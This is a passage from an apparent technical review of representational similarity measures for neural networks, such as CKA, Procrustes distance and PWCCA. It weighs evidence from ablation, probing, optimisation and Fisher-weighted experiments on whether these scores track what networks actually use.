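Other work on language models shows directly that variance can be a poor guide to importance. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the strongest directions in the middle layers of GPT-2, a small language model with 768 dimensions per layer. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95 per cent of the variance but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions and 99.9 per cent of the variance, perplexity was still 145. Two networks could therefore match on nearly all their variance and still differ in most of what they need to predict text well. The test shows that the weak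 directions matter together, not that the strong ones are unimportant. In a separate test, small changes of equal size affected GPT-2's predictions about equally in every direction.

Massive activations, which are extreme values in a few units, may partly explain why so few directions hold so much variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines their effect on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a layer's activations down into many candidate features. Researchers usually judge these tools by how much variance they reconstruct and by how much removing, or ablating, each feature damages the model. Massive activations distort both measures, so ablation results also need careful interpretation.

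The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more targeted experiment. Researchers identified the part of a language model's activity that most affects which words it is likely to produce later. In the task they tested, changing this part had a larger effect than changing the rest, even though this part accounted for less of the variance. Some advantage was to be expected because the researchers had selected this part for its influence on the output, and the review cautions that the result may not carry over to other conditions.

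## Do the scores track what networks do when they are tested?

Variance is an unreliable guide to what a network uses, but a similarity score could still be useful if it tracked how similarly real networks behave. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed a way to check this, using two requirements from statistical testing. A measure should be sensitive, reacting to changes that alter behaviour, and specific, ignoring changes that don't.

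They first ran two informal trials on BERT, a language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 units. The specificity trial compared copies of BERT trained from different random starts, which they assumed were essentially alike. PWCCA did badly, putting the seventh layers of two copies further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. CKA correctly rated the seventh layer as closer to the other copy's seventh layer than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network. Procrustes distance fell in between and could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

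### Deleting the weak directions

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues removed a layer's principal components one at a time, starting with the weakest. At each stage they trained a new linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the remaining activations whether a sentence's sentiment was positive or negative. They also used the similarity measure to compare the reduced layer with the intact one. They counted a change as detectable once the measured difference exceeded that between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts.

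With BERT's last layer intact, the probe was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. PWCCA detected the removal of components after about 55 per cent were gone, when accuracy was down to 75 per cent. Procrustes distance detected it after about 85 per cent were gone, when accuracy was 70 per cent. CKA did not detect it until 97 per cent were gone, leaving about 23 of 768. Accuracy was then 63 per cent, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

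Removing the weakest components first is about the hardest test for CKA, because CKA weights each direction by its squared variance. If the researchers had removed the strongest components first, CKA would have fallen immediately, whether or not the probe needed them. The test therefore shows that CKA can miss the loss of weak but useful directions, but it does not measure how often CKA falls when only strong but useless directions are lost.

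### From probes to behaviour

Ding and colleagues then replaced the informal trials with a general procedure. They collected many representations, measured some ability of each, and used the one that scored highest as the reference. For every other representation, they recorded how far it scored below the reference and how different from the reference the similarity measure rated it. The rank correlation between these two lists is high if the representations that the measure rates as more different also score further below the reference.

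The text models were versions of BERT, and the image models were 100 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Ability was measured either by the accuracy of a probe or by the network's own accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, such as pairs of sentences that share their words although one doesn't follow from the other. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, averaged over layers when the researchers tested more than one. The image comparisons have no PWCCA scores because the layers had more units than there were inputs.

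| What varied | Ability measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: layer and training seed | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Text: layer and training seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Text: deleted components and training seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Text: fine-tuning seed | Network's accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
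| Text: training and fine-tuning seeds | Network's accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Text: training and fine-tuning seeds | Network's accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Images: layer and training seed | Probe, 100 classes of photograph | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Images: layer and training seed | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Images: training seed | Network's accuracy on corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

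The most encouraging result for behaviour came from the misleading sentence pairs. Although the researchers computed the scores from ordinary sentences only, the scores partly predicted how the networks would handle the misleading ones. PWCCA did slightly better than Procrustes distance on these pairs and clearly better than CKA. The result also undermines the assumption behind the first informal trial, because networks that differ only in their random seed can behave quite differently on unusual inputs. Some of PWCCA's apparent oversensitivity to the seed therefore reflected real differences.

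In the text comparisons, the correlations are high wherever the scores are tested against a probe and mostly low where they are tested against the network's own accuracy. This could be because the measures detect changes in what a decoder could extract but miss changes in what the network uses. It could also be because the networks being compared differ by different amounts. The comparisons with probes include different layers or heavily damaged ones, which differ a lot, while the others include only networks trained from different seeds. Ding and colleagues suggest that the last text comparisons may have failed because accuracy varied less there. On the misleading pairs, it had ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to test the scores against both a probe and the network's own accuracy on the same set of changes.

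### Ablation with two yardsticks

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, ablated groups of units in trained networks and measured two losses. The first was the loss of linear decodability, or how much worse a linear decoder did on what was left of the layer. The second was the loss of performance when the network's own later layers processed the damaged activations. They then compared the similarity scores with both losses to see which the scores matched better.

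Every measure tested was more sensitive to the loss of decodability than to the loss of performance. Procrustes distance and CKA did better on average than versions of CCA with regularisation, which stabilises the calculation when directions are weak, but their lead was smaller when the measures were judged by performance. A measure can therefore do well partly because it reflects information that the network doesn't use, and a ranking of measures based on probes need not hold for behaviour.

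A network can lose its function even when the information in a layer remains decodable. For example, a layer might have two units that both carry the species of the animal, (u, u), and a readout that copies the first and gives the second a weight of zero. Ablating the first unit by setting it to zero makes the network's output zero for every photograph, so it can no longer tell cats from dogs. A new decoder can still read the species perfectly from the second unit. Between the layer before and after ablation, CKA and the Procrustes cosine are both 1, and the regression and CCA scores are also perfect. Like decodability, these scores don't reflect the network's complete loss of function.

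Spare copies like this are probably common in wide layers. The network uses the feature, but this copy lies in the null space of the readout, and a score computed from activations cannot distinguish it from the copy the readout uses.

Ablation can also produce errors in both directions within one layer. In the earlier example, the layer is (u, 3s), where u is species and s is brightness, and the readout uses only u. Ablating this layer gives the following scores against the intact layer.

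| Unit ablated | Effect on the output | What a decoder loses | CKA | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3s | None | Brightness | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Species, u | Species lost entirely | Species | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Each ablation removes exactly one of the two features available to a decoder, so decodability falls by the same amount in both cases if both features count equally. Performance falls only in the second case. The two scores track neither decodability nor performance, because they depend on the strength of the missing unit. Mean canonical correlation is 1 in both cases, since the one surviving direction matches perfectly.

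The finding of Hayne and colleagues fits the mathematics. Harvey and colleagues showed that several of these measures are averages over linear decoders that a researcher could fit, so we would expect them to follow decoders in general at least as closely as they follow the network's actual readout. The experiment adds evidence that a gap between the two appears in trained networks. The derivation alone could not show this, because training might have left little in a layer beyond what the network uses, and then comparing the measures with either one would have given similar results.

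Ablation also has weaknesses as a test. Suppose a unit's activity is always close to 10, and later layers rely on that constant level. Setting the unit to zero could ruin the output, even though the unit carried almost no information about the input. A decoder would lose nothing, and the similarity scores would hardly change, because their calculation begins by subtracting each unit's average. Disruptions like this could cause some of the gap between performance and decodability, and replacing a unit's activity with its average would avoid them. Units also mix features, as in the pet-sorting layer, so a drop in performance shows that the network needed the unit but not which of the unit's features it needed.

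Neither weakness undermines the main result much, because the scores still agree with the decoder in the spare-copy example, which involves no unusual activations elsewhere in the layer and no mixing of features. Hayne and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to interpret networks choose measures that have done well in ablation tests.

### High scores without the task

Researchers can also test a similarity score by starting with random numbers and pushing the score up, rather than damaging a layer and watching the score fall. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) took tables of random numbers with the same shape as recordings from monkeys' brains. They adjusted the numbers by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks, until each table's similarity to the recording was close to its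 maximum. During the optimization, they tested how well a linear decoder could recover the variables of the monkeys' task from the table.

The study used five sets of recordings. In two of them, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion, depending on a cue. Neurons in the recorded areas carry information about which rule applies. For recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in directing gaze, the artificial tables could reach a CKA near 1 even though a decoder recovered the rule less accurately from them than from the real neurons. Unregularised linear regression also gave scores near 1 to tables that lacked task information present in the recordings, as did some settings of regression with regularisation and held-out conditions.

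The reason is the order in which the artificial tables acquired the recording's principal components, with the strongest always first. Weaker components appeared at fairly modest scores with Procrustes, but only at very high scores with CKA. The order hardly changed when Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance in each component, so it depended little on what the neurons were encoding.

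They also derived how much a score drops if noise of equal variance replaces a single component. The drop is roughly the component's share of the squared variances for CKA and its share of the variance for the Procrustes cosine, which matches the weights described earlier. Suppose one component accounts for half of a layer's variance and five others for a tenth each. Replacing one of the five with noise lowers the Procrustes cosine from 1 to 0.90 but CKA only to 0.97. If the network's decision depends on that component alone, CKA can be 0.97 even though the network has lost all the information it needs for the decision.

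Cloos and colleagues report Procrustes as an angle rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes the contrast look larger. The rescaling turns a cosine of 0.90 into an angular score of 0.71, and a CKA of 0.97 into 0.84. Consistent with this, they found that angular CKA is more sensitive to weak components than ordinary CKA. Rescaling makes small losses near the top of the scale easier to see, but it cannot change which of two networks scores as closer on a given measure, because a larger cosine always means a smaller angle. Switching between CKA and Procrustes can change that ranking.

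How high a score must be to count as good depends on the measure and the recordings. Cloos and colleagues noted the score at which a decoder had recovered most of the task information in the recording. For one set of recordings from the prefrontal cortex, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 might count as good for those recordings, but recordings from the frontal eye field required more than 0.8. When they compared the two sets with networks trained on the monkeys' task, which networks came out as the most brain-like also depended on the measure.

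They also optimised two measures at once to find which combinations of scores could occur together. For the frontal eye field, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 also guaranteed a score of at least 0.9 under unregularised regression. Angular Procrustes, the stricter measure, is therefore more informative when a researcher can report only one score.

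The tables in this experiment are not networks and have no later layers, so the test is again whether the task information can be decoded from them. A trained network might also never produce such a table. Some tables encoded the task better than the neurons did, and the researchers could not explain this by the removal of noise in weak components. The experiment shows that a high score does not guarantee that the information a task requires is present, so separate evidence is needed that a model with a brain-like score carries it.

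### Low scores without a change in function

Scores can also fall a long way while a network carries on as before. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when someone copies a layer's activations and shifts a subset of the inputs a distance c in one direction. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to that direction, the shift has no effect on anything the network does. They proved that as c grows, the CKA between the original and the shifted copy approaches

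ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √D.

Here ρ is the fraction of inputs whose activation vectors stay where they were, and m is the average of those vectors. E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and D is the participation ratio of the original activity, its effective number of dimensions.

Such a shift also adds an unused feature, which records whether a photograph was shifted. Its strength is set by c, much as k set the strength of the unused units in pairs A and B. Take a layer (u, v) that holds the species and the setting, in a network that outputs both, and add a third unit with outgoing weights of zero. If the third unit shifts half of the photographs, chosen without regard to species or setting, m is zero and CKA falls towards 0. If it shifts all the cats, it repeats the species information that the layer already held. Then m has length 1, the average squared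 length is 2 and D is 2, so CKA falls only to 0.71.

Shifting the cats is one case of a more general result. Davari and colleagues show that, for any two separable groups, moving one of them can lower CKA while the same boundary still separates them with the same margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest points. A classifier using that boundary would label the points the same way before and after the move.

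The same formula covers a failure with a different cause, in which a single photograph shifts relative to all the others and becomes an outlier. With 1,000 photographs and a layer whose activity spreads evenly over 25 dimensions, the score approaches 5/999, or about 0.005, as the photograph moves farther away, provided it started at a typical distance from the centre. Two layers can therefore, in principle, score as almost unrelated even though they agree on the other 999 photographs.

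The limit exaggerates the practical danger, because the outlier has to be extreme. In this example, CKA falls to 0.5 when the photograph moves about 19 times the typical distance from the centre, while the Procrustes cosine is still 0.86. But real networks sometimes produce dominant inputs. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work on very large image classifiers, whose later layers all seemed to resemble one another under CKA, forming a block in the table of scores. A few dominant images with shared characteristics turned out to cause the block.

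The two failures need different remedies. A researcher can look for an outlier in the activations and recompute the score without it. If the activations for half the photographs have shifted, the activations alone don't show whether the shift matters, so the researcher has to examine the next layer's weights or run an experiment on the network. An outlier can also affect behaviour if later layers respond to it, so removing it improves the comparison only for the remaining inputs.

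After working with shifted copies, Davari and colleagues used optimisation to alter a network's activations and obtain a chosen CKA. They could make the score high or low without substantially changing what the network did. Like the elephants that Braun and colleagues drew in the Gram matrix of a working network, this result shows what is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces such cases. Still, a low CKA alone is not enough to infer a difference in function.

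### The same scores with a different organisation

In the experiments so far, the problems came from features with the wrong weight or from a few stray inputs. Two networks can also hold much the same information but divide the work among their units differently. Bertram and colleagues created this difference in their digit classifiers by rewarding units for specialising in one digit. CKA hardly changed, as described earlier, and the other scores hardly changed either. Across 20 training runs of each kind, RSA comparisons with an ordinary network averaged 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.961 for specialised ones. A Procrustes-based score averaged 0.950 and 0.941, respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant.

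The networks did differ in which units contributed to their answers. The researchers estimated each unit's contribution from its activity and from how sensitive the output was to it. In the specialised networks, fewer units made most of the contribution to each digit, and the sets of units used for different digits overlapped less. Units that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected. A measure that compares how the units are arranged by their response profiles, and ignores how the inputs are arranged, fell from 0.96 to 0.50.

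Whether this counts against CKA depends on the question. CKA ignores rotations by design, and a rotation can turn specialised units into mixed ones, so it cannot identify which units are responsible for a computation. The evidence that the reorganisation altered behaviour is weaker. The specialised networks did worse on average on heavily blurred digits, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. On clear digits they were 98.3 per cent accurate, and the ordinary networks were 98.6 per cent accurate. The training reward also sharpened the units' responses and changed the connections at the same time, so it is unclear which of these changes caused the small loss of robustness.

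Stronger specialisation eventually lowered the scores. In a run with five times the reward, the network's similarity to the ordinary network was 0.94 by CKA and 0.90 by RSA, while accuracy stayed above 98 per cent. The scores are still less sensitive to this reorganisation than the other measure is.

Bertram and colleagues also compared small samples of neurons with the full population in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex. RSA and CKA were close to their maximum for a well-chosen 5 per cent of the population (57 of 1,139 neurons in the retina), and random samples also scored highly. They then picked samples of about 100 neurons, some spread across every type of response and others confined to a few types. Both kinds scored near the maximum on most measures. The exception was the accuracy of a classifier that labels each stimulus by its nearest neighbours, which in one set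 of recordings fell from 0.80 for the spread-out sample to 0.20 for the confined one. Leaving out whole types of neuron therefore greatly reduced performance on a concrete task, while the scores based on overall geometry remained high.

### Too few inputs and the wrong yardstick

Some poor results are due to sample size and have nothing to do with what networks use. High scores from regression without held-out data are partly an example. The prefrontal recordings that Cloos and colleagues used have 1,080 rows, from 72 conditions at 15 moments each, and 448 columns after they discarded the weakest components. A table of pure noise with those dimensions should explain about 448/1,079 of the variance, an R² of 0.42, before any optimisation. The missing PWCCA results for images in the comparisons by Ding and colleagues have a similar cause. More inputs or held-out data would help in both cases,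 but not with the spare copy of the species or the strong brightness unit, where the scores have no sampling error.

A low correlation can also result from a flaw in the test rather than in the similarity measure. Ding and colleagues judged networks by differences in accuracy, but two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. If each classifies 90 per cent of 1,000 photographs correctly, they may give different answers on as many as 200, yet the difference in accuracy is zero. A similarity measure that detected this disagreement would score worse on the test. Partly for this reason, Ding and colleagues used the most accurate network as the reference, since two weak networks may be weak in different ways. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

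The behavior used to judge a score may also involve inputs that the score was not computed from. A network's accuracy on corrupted photographs depends on how its layers respond to corruption, but Ding and colleagues computed the scores from clean photographs. The near-zero correlations there could mean that the measures ignore functionally important directions, or equally that the clean photographs did not bring out the relevant differences in any direction. The ablation tests are easier to interpret on this point because they concern damage that the researchers inflicted themselves.

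### Why no measure wins everywhere

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) applied eight commonly used similarity measures to vision models and checked how well each agreed with measures of the models' behaviour. Procrustes distance and linear CKA, which both compare overall geometry, agreed best. This is encouraging for ordinary use, because the test used existing models and their responses, with no one trying to manipulate the score. The result doesn't contradict the ablation results. Hayne and colleagues also found these two measures ahead on average, and a measure can agree with behaviour better than its rivals do while still agreeing more closely with what a decoder could extract than with behaviour.

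CKA's good results there are also compatible with its insensitivity to deleted components, because it gives most weight to the strongest directions. Different models may differ in those directions in ways that affect behaviour, and CKA detects such differences well. Deleting the weakest components leaves the strongest directions unchanged, so CKA misses the change. PWCCA showed the opposite pattern in the results of Ding and colleagues. It did best when the important differences lay in weak components or in the fine-tuning seed, and worst when the task was to tell layers apart despite differences in the seed. Procrustes distance usually scored close to the best measure, averaging 0.58 for text, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and 0.30 for images, against 0.31 for CKA. Those margins are too small to make it the best measure overall, and it did no better than the others on the hardest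 comparisons.

A benchmark also has to assume which networks are alike. Ding and colleagues first assumed that a change of random seed is unimportant and then found that it sometimes matters. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of 24 measures for networks that process graphs, language and images, makes its assumptions explicit through six tests, each of which defines which representations should be similar. A measure's rank depends on which of those definitions suits the comparison being made. Someone who wants to know whether two networks use the same features needs a test that involves the later layers, because a measure can pass a test based on decoders by responding to features that neither network uses.

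## Can a score be weighted by what the later layers respond to?

A researcher can account for the later layers and still use a standard measure such as CKA or Procrustes distance. Before computing the score, they rescale each direction of a layer according to how strongly the network's output responds to it.

### From a small change to a set of weights

Take one photograph, and let h be the list of activations it produces in the layer. The later layers turn h into class scores. Their Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every unit, so a small change d in the layer changes the scores by about e = Jd. If the classifier gave class i the probability pᵢ before the change, it now gives it pᵢ exp(eᵢ)/Σⱼ pⱼ exp(eⱼ). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities is therefore

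log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(eⱼ) − Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ.

When e is small, the first term is roughly the mean of the eᵢ, weighted by the probabilities, plus half their variance. The second term subtracts the mean. That leaves half the variance, which equals ½eᵀHe with H = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Statisticians call H the Fisher information of the output. Substituting Jd for e gives

divergence ≈ ½ dᵀGd, where G = JᵀHJ.

(This G is unrelated to the decoder penalty G used earlier.) If d lies in a direction that does not affect the output, dᵀGd is zero. For a network with numerical outputs and squared error, H is the identity, and dᵀGd is the squared change in the outputs.

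Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the formula in *FishBack* to steer language models. Steering means adding a vector to a layer's activations to change one aspect of the output, such as the tense of a verb. They used G to find the vector that disturbs other predictions least. When they replaced G with the identity, which treats all directions alike, the disturbance grew by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small and by 1.8 and 2.5 in two 8-billion-parameter models. This is good evidence that G describes what a real model's output responds to, at least for changes of the size used in steering.

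To turn G into a similarity score, we average it over all the inputs to get Ḡ, then multiply the representation matrix X by the square root of Ḡ. We do the same for the second network, using its own Ḡ. Two photographs are then far apart in a weighted layer only if they differ in ways that affect the output.

The weighting acts on directions rather than individual units. The first pet-sorting layer has units a = s + p and b = s − p, where s is the species and p the position. The readout adds them, so J is (1, 1) and both weighted units equal (a + b)/√2, or √2 s. Neither weighted unit contains the position, so CKA with the layer that held only the species rises from 0.95 to 1.

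Computing G in full for each input takes a lot of computation in a large model, but the average Ḡ is easier to estimate. For each input, we draw a label from the network's predicted probabilities and compute the gradient g of that label's log-probability with respect to the layer. The average of ggᵀ over many draws approaches Ḡ, and each draw takes one backward pass through the later layers.

### What the weighting corrects

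Pair A consists of (u, 3s) and (v, 3s), and pair B of (u, 3s) and (u, 3t). Each readout copies the first unit, so Ḡ has a 1 for that unit and zeros elsewhere. Weighting therefore leaves u and v in pair A, which are independent, and u and u in pair B. CKA, the Procrustes cosine, regression R² and the canonical correlation of the remaining direction are all 0 for pair A and 1 for pair B.

The weighting also removes differences that the readout undoes. Suppose an invertible matrix Q turns every h into Qh, and the later layers begin by reversing the change. Their Jacobian becomes JQ⁻¹, so Ḡ becomes Q⁻ᵀḠQ⁻¹, where Q⁻ᵀ is the transpose of Q⁻¹. The representation matrix becomes XQᵀ, and the weighted Gram matrix is

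XQᵀ (Q⁻ᵀḠQ⁻¹) QXᵀ = XḠXᵀ,

the same as before. The invertible changes that Braun and colleagues studied therefore no longer affect any score that depends only on the Gram matrix. If the later layers do not reverse the change, the score can fall, as it should.

| Layers | Readouts | Outputs | CKA | Weighted CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, 3s) and (v, 3s), pair A | Copy the first unit | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0 |
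| (u, 3s) and (u, 3t), pair B | Copy the first unit | Identical | 0.01 | 1 |
| (10u, s) and (u, 10s) | Both recover u | Identical | 0.02 | 1 |
| (u, 10s) in both | One recovers u, the other s | Unrelated | 1 | 0 |
| Nine copies of u and one of v, and the reverse | Compensate for the copies | Identical | 0.22 | 1 |

The last row shows the problem of duplicated units that Yamins and Nayebi analysed. They propose instead removing the redundant part of each network's similarity table before comparing the tables. They prove that the corrected RSA score has a simple positive relationship with regression, but leave for future work the test of whether the correction makes the measures agree better in practice.

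Weighting also removes the spare copy of the species, which kept every standard score perfect even after the unit that the readout used was ablated. After the same ablation, nothing remains in the weighted layer.

### Where the weighting adds nothing

At the last hidden layer, the correction goes so far that it discards the representation. With a linear readout W and squared error, J is W for every input, so Ḡ is WᵀW. The weighted Gram matrix is then

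XWᵀWXᵀ = (XWᵀ)(XWᵀ)ᵀ,

and XWᵀ is the table of the network's outputs. The researcher could have obtained the same score by comparing the outputs and never looking at the layer. For a classifier that produces probabilities, the class scores are weighted by the average H, but H also depends only on the outputs, so the comparison is still one of behaviour.

In a linear network this happens at every layer, because J is the same for all inputs. The weighting can therefore add something only at layers followed by nonlinear computation.

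Suppose two networks classify whether an animal in a photograph is facing the light. Let t be the direction the animal faces and ℓ the side the light comes from, each +1 or −1 and independent of the other, so the correct answer is tℓ. The first network has an early layer (t, ℓ, 3s), where s is the brightness, and its later layers multiply the first two units. The corresponding layer of the second network is (tℓ, 3s), which already contains the answer, and its later layers only copy the first unit. Both networks give the same output for every photograph, and neither uses the brightness. Ordinary CKA between the two layers is 81/√(83 × 82), or 0.98, almost all of it due to brightness.

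For the first network, J is (ℓ, t, 0). Averaging G over the photographs gives weights of 1, 1 and 0, so the weighted layer holds t and ℓ. The second network's weighted layer holds tℓ, which is uncorrelated with either, so weighted CKA is 0. The networks have identical outputs, but this time the low score is informative, because the second network has already computed the answer, tℓ, at this layer, while the first network's later layers still have to multiply t and ℓ.

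### Using the network's own derivatives

Nobody seems to have published a test of this exact score on pairs of trained networks, but some published methods use the same derivatives. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the mathematically closest one, which studies a single network and finds the directions in a layer that matter to the rest of the computation. The method whitens the layer and drops directions with almost no variance. It then calculates the Jacobian to the next layer for every input, stacks these Jacobians into one matrix and takes its singular value decomposition. It drops directions with singular values near zero, which have almost no effect on the next layer, and scales the rest by their singular values. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, so a direction's weight also depends on its importance to layers beyond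 the next one.

If we ignore the dropped directions, the Gram matrix of the rescaled features is XḠXᵀ, up to a constant, where G = JᵀJ and J is the Jacobian of the next layer's features instead of the output. Whitening doesn't change this matrix, because the Jacobian is adjusted to match. Applying CKA to two networks' rescaled features would therefore give a version of the weighted score. Bushnaq and colleagues did not do this, but their experiments test whether the derivatives pick out useful directions.

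The method did well on small networks. Across five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, principal component analysis left about 14 irrelevant features in the middle layer, while the new basis left 3. The researchers judged relevance by a feature's interactions with later layers, which favours a method built on such interactions. The result was stronger in a small classifier of everyday images, where the method isolated a single direction separating animals from vehicles. Setting the activity along that direction to the average for the correct group raised accuracy across all ten classes from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. In GPT-2 Small and another language model, the method gave no substantial improvement over principal components. The researchers also tried the Jacobian to the final layer, as in the derivation above, and found similar results with more computation.

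Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, built a gradient-based CKA for comparing networks. For each network, they make one Gram matrix from the activations and another from the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations. They multiply the two matrices entry by entry and compare the products across networks. The gradient of the log-probability, g, is always zero when averaged over a network's own predictions, so they average over a flattened version of the predictions instead. Averaging ggᵀ rather than g would also avoid the problem, and would give G.

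The researchers trained 33 image classifiers, 11 on each of three data sets, two of everyday objects and one of house numbers. As they had hoped, the combined score was highest for networks trained on the same data set, and it was higher between the two object data sets than between either of them and the house numbers. CKA on activations alone showed no sensible pattern across data sets. But the networks being compared had received different images, and the researchers used random mixing to produce tables of equal size, so the rows did not correspond. The test, from a paper marked as work in progress, therefore provides little evidence about unused features in networks shown the same inputs.

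The two-pair example suggests that this score would correct only half of the problem. Treat each network's output as the log-odds of its answer. For the layer (u, 3s), the gradient is proportional to u, so each entry of the combined table is proportional to

uᵢuⱼ(uᵢuⱼ + 9sᵢsⱼ) = 1 + 9(uᵢsᵢ)(uⱼsⱼ).

The brightness that the later layers don't use is still there, now multiplied by the species. The formula gives 1/82, or 0.01, for both pairs, so pair A no longer gets a high score, but pair B still gets a low one. Multiplying the Gram matrices changes how much each pair of photographs counts, while multiplying the activations by the square root of Ḡ removes the unused directions.

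### Using a readout fitted by the researcher

Derivatives cannot be used with brain recordings, because nobody can calculate how an animal's later processing would respond to a change in each neuron. A researcher can still fit a readout for a task and compare only what the readout extracts. Decision variable correlation, the score that resisted irrelevant fluctuations in Qian and colleagues' simulation, works this way.

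For each pair of classes, such as boats and cars, the method reduces both representations to the same number of principal components, usually 25. In each representation, it finds the axis that best separates the two classes and records each image's position along it, called the decision variable. The score is the correlation between the two representations' decision variables, calculated within each class. Separating boats from cars is therefore not enough for a high score, because the representations must also agree on which boats are easy to tell from cars and which are hard.

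Noise would make even identical observers correlate imperfectly. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each observer's units in half and find a decision variable for each half. They take the geometric mean of the four correlations between one observer's halves and the other's, then divide it by the geometric mean of the two correlations between halves of the same observer.

They applied the score to the last hidden layers of 43 networks trained on ImageNet and to recordings of 100 neurons from each of two monkeys, which had viewed 3,200 images in eight classes. The monkeys' decision variables had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The networks' correlation with the monkeys averaged 0.29, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet resembled the monkeys less (a correlation of −0.70). The average was 0.27 for networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images and 0.24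 for those trained on larger data sets.

These differences concern information relevant to the eight-way task. But the networks' own readouts distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, and no network used the axis fitted to separate these boats from these cars. Two networks could therefore have similar best axes but rely on different axes. The initial reduction could also discard a weak feature that the task needs, as happened to the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, although Qian and colleagues report that their findings held when they varied this step. The ceiling of 0.57 is uncertain because it is based on only two monkeys. The researchers leave a systematic comparison with other similarity measures to future work.

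Readout-weighted versions of RSA and CKA also exist. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) includes "voxel-encoding" forms of both, which fit a linear readout from a network's features to brain responses and then compute the score from the readout's predictions. The paper uses these scores as a supplementary check. The scores emphasise features that help predict brain responses, whether or not the network uses those features.

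### Comparing how networks would learn

Another use of gradients is to ask whether two tasks would change a network's weights in similar ways. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, studies this for a linear output head. For one example with activations a and output error e (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer), the gradient with respect to the head's weights is the outer product of a and e. The Fisher matrix F of a task averages the products of all pairs of entries in this gradient. Fisher alignment is the cosine between two tasks' Fisher matrices, and its numerator is

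⟨F, F′⟩ = E[(a·a′)² (e·e′)²],

where the unprimed example comes from one task and the primed example from the other. Both the activations and the errors have to overlap for two tasks to align.

Sweeney uses this to prove that no score computed from activations alone can determine the alignment. Suppose two tasks use the same network and the same photographs, but one labels them "cat" or "dog" and the other labels them "indoors" or "outdoors". The activations are identical. If each task involves only its own two outputs, their errors never fall on the same output, so e·e′ is always 0 and the alignment is 0. The alignment of the first task with itself is 1. An activation-only measure receives the same two matrices in both comparisons, so it must return the same score. Therefore, no formula can convert CKA into Fisher alignment.

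The argument has the same form as the earlier one about two readouts on a shared layer, but it concerns future weight updates rather than what a network does now. The two quantities can still be related in practice. In a vision transformer, CKA correlated with exact Fisher alignment at 0.43.

Sweeney then tested an efficient estimate of the alignment for choosing training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment, the prompts were fixed and only the label words changed, so the activations were the same for every task. Activation-only scores picked the best source 20 per cent of the time, which is chance, and the Fisher estimate picked it 66.7 per cent of the time. This shows that the errors carry useful information, but the design guaranteed that activation-only scores would fail. Across 100 more natural text domains, the two approaches performed comparably.

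Fisher alignment needs a shared set of outputs, and here it compares tasks, so it can't simply replace CKA as a score between two networks' hidden layers. Comparing activations and errors separately can also mislead. In Sweeney's results for the vision transformer, the product of the two separate similarities was negatively correlated with the exact alignment, because it ignores which errors go with which activations.

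### Corrections for other problems

Some similar-sounding corrections don't take the later layers into account. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses the concern that two networks can look alike merely because both preserve similarities already present in the images. For each layer, its deconfounded CKA finds the multiple of the inputs' Gram matrix that best fits the layer's Gram matrix and subtracts it. It then discards any negative eigenvalues and compares what is left.

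In an illustration by Cui and colleagues, CKA between the first layers of two networks with heavily randomised weights was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy. Deconfounding changed these scores to 0.43 and 0.72, respectively. It also helped to distinguish pairs of trained networks from random ones in the early and middle layers, but neither the original nor the deconfounded CKA could do so in the last two of eight blocks. When they used the scores to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted photographs, deconfounding raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

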